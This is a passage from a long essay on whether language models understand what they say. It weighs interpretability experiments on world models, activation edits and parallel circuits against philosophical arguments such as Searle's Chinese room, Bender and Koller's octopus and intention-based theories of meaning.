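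h → h − β·u(old) + α·u(new)

Here u(old) and u(new) are the two directions, and α and β set the strength of the edit. If the edit changes the output as a real change in the fact should, the network uses what the researchers found. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby".

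Both methods need controls. A powerful probe can learn to compute the answer itself, so researchers also try it on an untrained network, where it ought to do much worse. Almost any large edit will disturb a network, so researchers compare the edit's effect with that of a same-sized edit in a random direction.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Placing a disc flips every line of the opponent's discs that lies between it and another of the player's own discs, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on game transcripts that listed only the squares played, in order. The network never received a board or the rules. Its task was to predict legal next moves, whether or not they were good.

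It could not have done this by memorising games. The larger of the two datasets in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) contains 23,796,010 games, most of them about sixty moves long. After only ten moves, Othello already allows more possible move sequences than that dataset has games.

Linear probes read the board from this network poorly, so Li and colleagues needed nonlinear ones. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the failure to how the squares were labelled. The earlier probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights cannot track its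 colour. With the labels changed, the linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) were right 90.8% of the time at the first layer and 99.5% from the sixth of the eight layers onwards. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers tested for the wrong variable.

The network also uses its internal board to make predictions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers changed the state of a square in the network's activations without changing the list of moves, and the network's predictions changed accordingly. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that the predictions remain accurate even for positions that no real game could reach, which a table of stored games would not contain.

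The Othello result is among the clearest evidence for an internal model. It refutes the claim that training on next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. But the network had to learn only Othello, which has 64 squares, three possible states for each square and a handful of rules.

### A city map that the outputs hid

Keyon Vafa and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as N, NW or E. The most accurate network's turns were legal 99% of the time. Yet the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets that pointed in impossible directions and jumped over other streets. Performance also fell sharply when they forced the taxi away from its destination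 on three quarters of its moves. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found the map inside that network. For 99.6% of the intersections they observed, they could tell from the activations with at least 90% accuracy when the taxi was there. They also found the streets, though less perfectly represented. When they added the pattern for an intersection to the activations and fed in a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 76.6% of cases.

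They then edited the network's activations to change the taxi's encoded position. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at the first, they replaced its position pattern with the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 such scenes, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection. It never chose that move without an edit, and it chose it in 8% of scenes when they inserted the patterns of random intersections.

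The bad routes came from errors in locating the taxi on the map. The network has to fit patterns for 4,516 intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Usually the pattern for the true position is the most active. When the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination, that pattern weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then tends to choose a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that Vafa and colleagues had used to reconstruct the map. Many of these errors still result in a legal turn, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns.

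When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after each move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detours still failed, so either the repair was incomplete or something else also goes wrong.

The rescue does not extend to every network in the comparison. The one with the good map had trained on random walks, in which the taxi wanders. Two others had trained on the shortest route to the destination, or on the shortest route with some noise added:

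| Training rides | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Test rides with no illegal turn | Forced detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The pessimistic conclusion of 2024 seems right for the first two networks. They had some representation of the direction of the destination but little of the map, presumably because taxi trips that always follow the best route give little information about the streets off it. The first network was also smaller, which may have contributed. Even with the same subject and training objective, what a network learns depends heavily on the examples it sees.

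The random-walk network poses a problem for the model account because it has an accurate map and uses it, yet still gets lost. It resembles the person in Chen and colleagues' example whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it. The network also poses a problem for inferring internal structure from behaviour, since no one could tell from the routes alone whether it had a bad map or a good map and a wrong estimate of its position.

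In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks on the paths of planets. According to Drożdż and Heilbron's summary, the networks predicted well but failed to recover Newtonian mechanics. A planet's path is close to an ellipse, which can be extended from a few known points without any notion of force, much as Kepler's laws described the planets' motion before Newton explained it. A network that does this will predict a planet's next position very well but be of no help with a different question about the same forces.

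The orbit study, like the first taxi study, evaluated the networks by their performance, in this case on further tasks with the same underlying structure. These networks too could conceivably have contained a better internal model than their outputs suggested. However, a law of motion is useful because it applies to new problems, and a network that cannot apply it to them does not understand the law in any sense that would matter to a physicist.

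### Stories, fruit and spiders

Each of these networks learned one small domain, whereas a language model learns from text about almost everything. Much of what it has to represent, such as who moved a key and where they put it, changes from one sentence to the next.

In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron tested this with short stories about tidying a room. In one, Mia puts a pen into a small box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet into the box. The reader then has to say where the coin is. They gave such stories to models of many sizes and to 48 people, who had up to 40 seconds to read each one. After they excluded participants who scored below 50%, the rest named the right place 75.3% of the time and chose the right one of two continuations 79.3% of the time. Their accuracy on the naming task fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories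 to 65.0% on the hardest. Two models with about 70 billion weights, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to perfect throughout.

In the Pythia family, accuracy at choosing the right continuation rose with model size, from 53.5% (barely above chance) at 70 million weights to 89.6% at 12 billion. The model with 410 million weights matched the human participants. But the human scores are probably a low standard. In the simplest stories, someone puts a book into a basket and nothing else happens to it, so anyone who answered wrong was most likely not paying attention.

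Models might have guessed the answer because keys are often in drawers. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel", or with things nobody puts in a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points, so the models must have followed the events of the story in some way. But the experiment looked only at outputs, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge, so it cannot identify the mechanism. An earlier group had used a probe to read the state of objects from a model's activations, but later researchers found that most of the probe's accuracy came from trivial cases.

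A model can also form a representation that it largely doesn't use. Lepori and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle about a hidden grid with a different fruit in each cell. The models saw only a list of fruits from a walk across the grid, where each step moved to a neighboring cell. They then saw examples of a jump two cells to the right, such as from "lime" to "fig", and had to complete another. The activations for the fruits came to reflect the layout of the grid, but the models failed the task.

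In September, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) showed that prompting could narrow this gap. Putting up to 32 solved puzzles before the question, each with the fruits in different cells, improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. The researchers' probe assigned each fruit a point and predicted that two fruits were neighbours if their points were close together. It worked equally well with and without the solved puzzles, so the puzzles had not improved the models' grid. Erasing the grid from the activations did more damage, relative to erasing a random part of the same size, when the solved puzzles were there, so the models had come to rely on the grid more.

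The representation of the grid had also moved to different directions in the activation vector, perhaps ones that later layers could read more easily. The solved puzzles may have helped in other ways too, and Matsutani and colleagues mention shortcuts such as ruling out some of the fruits.

The most detailed of the 2026 experiments come from Anthropic, which studied its own Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July. The method finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that word at some later point. The researchers measure how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

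J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)

J is a table of such effects, called a Jacobian in calculus. The averaging separates the word the model is about to output from words it *could* use if the occasion arose.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" is active in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the number did, so the model seems to use the concept of a spider before it works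 out the number of legs. This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" pattern just contains a little of the pattern for "8".

The same edit can change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such edits gave the intended answer only 76 times, or 101 times when the edit was twice as strong. Failures were concentrated where the original pattern was weak. Edits to number words did especially badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers elsewhere or their method reads them poorly.

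Another experiment shows why reading activations is not enough. The researchers gave Claude several tasks involving Spanish passages, and "Spanish" was readable in the activations at similar rates in all of them. When they swapped it for "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage, and its answer to a question about a famous author who wrote in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into it. A probe would have detected "Spanish" in every task, although the model used that representation in only some of them.

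### Concepts, facts and principles

A pattern for "spider", a board position and a street map are very different kinds of structure. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort such findings into three tiers in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They assume that understanding means grasping connections, and each tier connects more than the one below it.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding. A model has it when a single internal feature, or direction in its activations, connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active for the bridge's name and descriptions in several languages and for pictures of it, and it reached its strongest values only when the bridge was involved. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about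 its physical form, Claude described itself as the bridge, with suspension cables, instead of saying it was an AI without a physical form. The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

A model has the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, when the links between its features correspond to facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and it keeps track as the facts change. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a medical example that is directly relevant to the doctor with the perplexing case. Anthropic's researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had it complete a sentence saying which other symptom to ask about. Its leading answer was "visual disturbances".

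Researchers traced the influence inside Claude from the symptoms through features for preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, to features for other symptoms of that disease. If Claude had only learned which medical words occur together, the influence should have run straight from the symptoms to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the leading answer became "decreased appetite", which fits a rival diagnosis, a biliary system disorder. The doctor would like this kind of evidence about her own patient, but the trace covers only one prompt, and a model could reason properly on that prompt and less well on others.

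The highest level is principled understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces a collection of separate facts. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one layer perform addition by representing numbers as positions on circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. With a period of 20, 8 is at 144° and 6 is at 108°, so their sum is at 252°, the position of 14. Numbers that differ by a multiple of the period share a position, so one circle is not enough to identify the answer. With a period of 5, for example, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. The model therefore combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the answer is the number that matches the position on every circle.

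The same neurons also work on problems that do not look like addition. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to use a circle with twelve positions instead. This general procedure, which one network applies to numbers, months, weekdays and hours, is the closest thing to EQUATION that anyone has found in a working language model.

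The tiers help specify what kind of structure a piece of evidence supports, but the lowest one sets a weak standard for "understanding". An image classifier with a reliable internal unit for strawberries would meet much of that standard, and few people would say that it understands strawberries. The third tier is much harder to dismiss, because a system with the general procedure can get new cases right for the same reason it got the old ones right.

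### Many mechanisms, one answer

The phrase "the preeclampsia feature" is a simplification, because it stands for several features with slightly different contents and similar effects. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is typical. They call it "polyphony", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel and jointly produce one output. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning and who know the case only from notes left by earlier jurors. Some notes are excellent and some are mistaken, and nobody presides, but the jury must still reach a single verdict.

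Some of the evidence concerns mechanisms that depend on each other. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway that estimates the sum as about 92 and another that uses only the last digits to compute that the answer ends in 5. Neither would be much use alone, but together they give 95. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model uses both a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

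Some mechanisms can replace each other. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, can complete a sentence about John giving a drink to Mary by copying the appropriate name. When researchers suppressed a component that does the copying, others in later layers took over. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task unaided, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found several sets that barely overlapped, although they should have kept finding the same mechanism if the task had depended on only one.

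Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Some models contain a circuit (a group of connected parts that carries out one procedure) that correctly checks whether an argument is logically valid. But these models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the content is.

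### Inferences that no longer hold

When a person explains something well, people normally expect them to be able to use it too. Polyphony makes this a risky assumption about a model, because different circuits may do the explaining and the using. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry, and then add the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. GPT-4o may have shown polyphony too when it defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues took this failure as a sign of Potemkin understanding, but Queloz and Beckmann point out that the model had the definition and recognised its own error, so its apparent understanding was not entirely illusory.

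Success is also weaker evidence than usual that a system has a general grasp of a subject. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were favourable. It did so reliably, partly because some actors' names had appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Swapping one name for another often reversed the model's verdict.

Failure also doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant structure. The structure may stay inactive, or the model may apply it to the wrong situation, as with the taxi. Other mechanisms may also outweigh it. Rai and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on a parenthesis-balancing task from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying reliable mechanisms already present. And a model that has to answer immediately may not have enough steps of computation to use the structure.

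Researchers who do look inside a model can make two further mistakes. First, they may find a sound circuit for a task, notice that it is inactive in some cases, and conclude that the model is guessing there, although a different circuit may be handling those cases equally well. Second, they may find a crude rule of thumb and conclude that the model does not understand. That conclusion is often fair for a pupil, such as a child who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more". But a model can combine a crude rule with other information to reach the right answer, as it does when it combines the estimate of "about 92" with the last digit.

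These arguments could make claims of understanding too easy to defend, since someone can always blame a failure on good circuitry that happened not to work. The taxi study is convincing because it located the map, showed that the network used it, and improved the routes by strengthening one signal. Without findings like these, hidden understanding is only a possibility. Even if it exists, it is of limited use to a doctor who gets the wrong diagnosis from a model that represents the disease correctly.

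### Are brains any different?

The obvious objection is that human brains also run many processes at once. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple parts, and Daniel Dennett argued that the brain produces "multiple drafts" with no central place where they come together. Different brain structures can also perform the same function, which neuroscientists call "degeneracy". People also give poor accounts of what they know. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover gaps in their knowledge when they have to explain it. If polyphony undermines ordinary judgements about what a model understands, it seems it should also undermine those judgements about people.

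Queloz and Beckmann accept the description of the brain but reply that ordinary judgements about people work in practice. A person who can explain a method can usually also apply it, predict its results and spot mistakes in it, and the principles they cite usually guide what they do. This may be because the brain coordinates its parts well, or because people have teachers, pen and paper, and other people to correct them. Either way, a parent who half remembers Kepler's laws and has to explain them to a child can test and revise the fragments until they fit together. Language models do not yet do this to the same extent.

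The reply is good, but it changes the claim. If brains are also polyphonic, then having many parallel mechanisms does not set models apart. Models differ from brains in how closely their abilities go together, a matter of degree that we can measure without looking inside the network. Much of the direct evidence also comes from old models, and even among those, o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent in the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues. Kelly and colleagues observed more recently that different questions are hard for models than for people, but they compared different kinds of task, not the ability to explain something with the ability to use it.

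The examples of polyphony come largely from GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all far behind current models. Queloz and Beckmann treat small models as proofs of what the transformer design makes possible. That is reasonable for sound circuits, since a large network should be able to form one if a small network can. But small models are weaker evidence that today's largest models are still as loosely coordinated. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave mixed results. A single edit from France to China altered the answers to several different questions, which suggests that the answers draw on a shared representation, as one would expect in a person who knows which country the conversation is about. However, the edit from Spanish to French left some tasks unchanged.

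Better coordination may not require new abilities. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The base model's activations already contained the patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. The researchers trained a simple classifier to select the next move and adjusted the base model's activations to match, which closed most of the gap between the two models. If training or outside tools can do the same for explaining and applying a method, the everyday inferences about models will become safer, even though the parallel mechanisms remain.

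## Whether understanding needs contact with the world, or consciousness

Some philosophers could accept every finding about the maps and circuits inside neural networks and still deny that a language model understands anything. The taxi network's activations contain a pattern that matches the streets of Manhattan, but the network has only processed numbers, and something must make that pattern about Manhattan. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". Some hold that a system can have it only through contact with the things its words stand for. Others hold that understanding also requires conscious experience.

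### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story like those it handled, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger can tell that he did not, although the story never says so. Schank's program could answer such questions using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the stories.

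Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back when others come in, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he does this by understanding the stories.

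In a slightly simplified version of the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the reasoning runs:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

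Searle thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would understand too. He denied only that running a program could be enough for understanding, whatever the hardware, because a program has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for handling symbols but the symbols aren't about anything. Test scores can't refute his argument, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers would be perfect.

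According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that he memorised everything and did all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still not know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers.

Several philosophers think that this answer fails, because a person could contain a second mind without sharing its knowledge. In David Cole's version of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies will express the memories and opinions of someone other than Searle, a person defined by the program and its data. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is that person,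 so Searle's failure to understand it is little evidence that no one there does.

I think Cole's point removes most of the support for the second premise, but it does not show that a second mind exists. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in one was the quality of the answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers are enough. He added that a stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody wants to say that stomachs understand.

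The robot reply accepts that the system in the room lacks understanding, but proposes that a computer could gain it if placed in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the arms, but he does not know this and learns no Chinese from it. His answer again depends on what the operator knows. If the robot's connection to hamburgers gives its symbols meaning, there is no obvious reason why the person doing the calculations would have to notice.

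### Rule books and learned representations

Unlike Searle's rule book, a language model represents how the meanings of words are related. Nonzero's newsletter article *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* bases its case against Searle on this difference. During training, a model builds a space with thousands of dimensions, in which words with related meanings lie close together, and it uses their positions to produce its answers. A simple version would be a chart that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). *Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, accepts that the original room does not understand Chinese, because its rule book has no such structure, but argues that this conclusion does not apply to language models.

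Searle had tried to answer this point in advance. He wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and that the person in the room could follow any program. The rule book could be a list of a model's weights, with instructions for multiplying and adding them. The person would need an absurdly long time to follow it and would still learn no Chinese.

But the learned representations strengthen the systems reply. Suppose Searle takes the small network that learned Othello from lists of moves and does its calculations by hand. He writes down legal moves without knowing that there is a game. A researcher with a probe could read the position of every disc from his scratch paper, and if she altered the numbers for one square, his next move would change accordingly. The paper would contain a structure that explains his moves, though he knows nothing about it. On the model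 account, this would be good evidence that the system has some understanding of Othello.

Searle could still say that the numbers represent a board only because the researcher interprets them that way. Experiments can establish that a structure exists and that the system uses it, but answering this objection also requires a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

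### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a dictionary. Someone who knows no words cannot learn a language from one, because every definition leads only to more words. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position, since it can learn which words go with which others but never encounters the things they refer to.

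Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, which works well for small talk. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as B by offering general praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

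The argument behind the story can be set out like this:

1. Text gives a learner only the forms of words, which is to say their spelling and order.
2. The meaning of a word lies in its relation to something outside language, such as a thing or what a speaker wants to communicate.
3. To use a word meaningfully, a learner must work out that relation from what it has received.
4. Nobody can work out the relation from forms alone.
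5. Therefore a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also use the bear to predict that such a system will fail when it needs to deal with something new. This prediction has not held up well for language models. Models can follow where objects with invented names end up in a story, and they have solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. They also learn from far more text than two islanders could exchange, including a great deal about bears. But success would not refute the numbered argument, because Bender and Koller held that even when the octopus's messages are useful, this is because A makes sense of them.

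### Words that refer through a community

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) deny premise 3, that a learner must work out for itself what a word refers to. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) retells one of their examples. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him and could not pick him out. The name refers to him because she got it from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models get their words in the same way, from "forms with particular histories of meaningful use".

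The usual objection comes from Saul Kripke, who developed much of the theory behind the example. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Kripke thought that speakers must intend to use a name as others do in order to borrow its reference. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) rejects the requirement, arguing that children and people who repeat words involuntarily still refer to things.

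New names are a harder case because no community has used them before. For example, a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one of its parts. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who raised the problem, suggest crediting the model with an intention if that best explains what it does.

The reply seems right about ordinary names, but it shows very little about understanding. Lucy refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him. Similarly, a model's word "preeclampsia" could refer to the disease even in an answer that is completely wrong about it. Records of the training data could show where a model got a name and how people used it there, but not whether borrowing a name also requires an intention, because that is a disagreement about what reference is.

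### Meaning as relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) deny premise 2, at least as a claim about all meaning. A perpetual motion machine cannot exist, so nobody has been in contact with one, yet the phrase is meaningful. They argue that its meaning comes from its place among other concepts, such as machine, energy and impossibility. "Justice" gets its meaning in a similar way. People's writing reflects these relations, so a model can learn them from text.

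This view fits logical words best. To mean *and* by "and", a person might only need to accept "A and B" when, and only when, they accept both A and B. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern if its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false. So these relations give a word its meaning only in a system where other things already have meaning.

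They make a related point with an imaginary language, English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on them would have the same weights. Nothing inside the model could then determine which language it was using.

However, English\* is harder to imagine than it sounds. If "rain" meant music in English\*, its speakers would still have to write that rain falls from clouds, fills puddles and soaks coats, so the meanings of all those words would have to change too. The two languages would still share the same system of relations between words, and that system seems to be a large part of what "rain" means. Text doesn't determine how the system as a whole connects to the world. Ned Block, whose work Piantadosi and Hill draw on, thought that a full account of a concept's role must include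 its links to perception and action.

Researchers can test how closely a model's inferences match people's, and for which concepts. Such tests could never distinguish a model of English from a model of English\*. Anyone who thinks the two models would understand different things has to appeal to their history, as with the AI therapist and Alex B.

### Images, actions and feedback

One can also accept the whole argument and reply that many current models learn from images as well as text. As Nonzero observes, someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and then ask what desserts to make with it. Bender and Koller's conclusion is about systems that learn only from form, so it does not apply to these models. Searle's answer to the robot reply would be that the camera only supplies more numbers. But these numbers depend on whether an apple is there, a connection to the world that the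 dictionary lacked.

An agent that edits a file, runs a program and receives an error message has another kind of contact with the world, because it is dealing with the actual file and program. A human programmer's contact with them is not much more direct, since it also goes through commands and text on a screen.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that a model's most important link to the world comes from feedback in posttraining. Millière and Buckner set out the underlying theory, in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. To call the response to a bee an error, rather than conclude that the state means "fly or bee", one needs to know the state's function. Evolution can give the frog's state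 a function, and Mollo and Millière argue that posttraining can do the same for a model's states, because it preserves those that help produce factually accurate answers. If so, a model might represent the world without ever having received an image, and images alone would not be enough.

People reward answers that seem accurate to them, so posttraining could select for plausibility instead of truth. Researchers can partly test this by comparing a model before and after posttraining and by looking for genuine misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner give a grammatical example in which a model continues a sentence about one key with a plural verb. If a probe finds that the model has encoded the subject as plural, and correcting that encoding also corrects the verb, then the model probably misrepresented the subject. Researchers could run the same kind of test on facts about the world. It would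 not prove that a state is about something because of a history of selection, since interpreting the result requires that theory.

Some philosophers think understanding requires more than any of these links. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Cheryl Chen, who says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". For example, we assume that a person who says "It's raining" has felt rain. This argument is persuasive for rain but much less so for algebra, because nobody has ever seen or touched a polynomial, and mathematicians also learn about polynomials largely from symbols. Understanding probably requires more contact with the world for some subjects than for others.

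### Do words need a speaker's intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a more sweeping conclusion than Bender and Koller's, and by a different route:

1. What a sentence means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions and related attitudes of whoever produces it.
2. Language models do not have the necessary attitudes.
3. Therefore their outputs have no meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman named Sita who sees something in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that her statement was still false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently. Pronouns work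 similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", only the speaker's intention settles who was wearing whose glasses.

They then argue more generally that words are only sounds or marks, which people could have used according to countless different conventions. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, so even the choice of convention depends on the speaker. The speaker's intentions do not have to be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and if the animal concept led her to speak, that is enough for an implicit intention.

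These examples show that an intention can decide between established meanings, but not that meaning requires an intention. When a sensor detects flooding and an automatic sign lights up with "bridge closed", the sign means that the bridge is closed, although nobody intended to say so at that moment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the sign's designers had a suitable intention in advance. But language models have designers too, and Koch's proposal starts from this fact.

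The second premise rests largely on how models process text, and the argument has a serious flaw there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Attention then adjusts the vector to the context, as in Keller and Eisenmann's example with the same word, so the two senses can have quite different vectors by the later layers.

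The flaw matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as an internal representation that explains what the speaker says. Swapping Claude's "spider" pattern for "ant" changed its answer, which looks like evidence of such a representation. The same mistake affects their reply to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the information the model associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for "Muhammad", so when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score, it might be referring to a famous boxer. But the later vectors would reflect the context of a conversation about that customer's account.

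They also argue that a transformer cannot distinguish vectors that stand for words from vectors that stand for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. But the electrical impulses that travel to the brain from the eye and from the ear are also much alike. If the causes of those impulses and their effects on behaviour can make them about different things in Sita, anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the same could not be true of the vectors in a model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point to the random selection of each token, which can make a model answer the same question inconsistently. This argument is weaker now that models can be as consistent as GPT-6.2 Astra was in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

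This leaves the second premise without adequate support, though it doesn't prove that models have intentions in any richer sense. Experiments can at least partly test that premise, since researchers can look for separate representations of the two kinds of bat and check whether they affect the output. The first premise depends on judgements about cases like Sita's, and no experiment on a model could settle it.

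Even if the conclusion were true, people could still gain knowledge from a model's output, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept. They compare the output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. The reader supplies what they call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. For example, a user who asks which mammals can fly will read "bat" as the animal and learn something true.

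### Meaning on the reader's side

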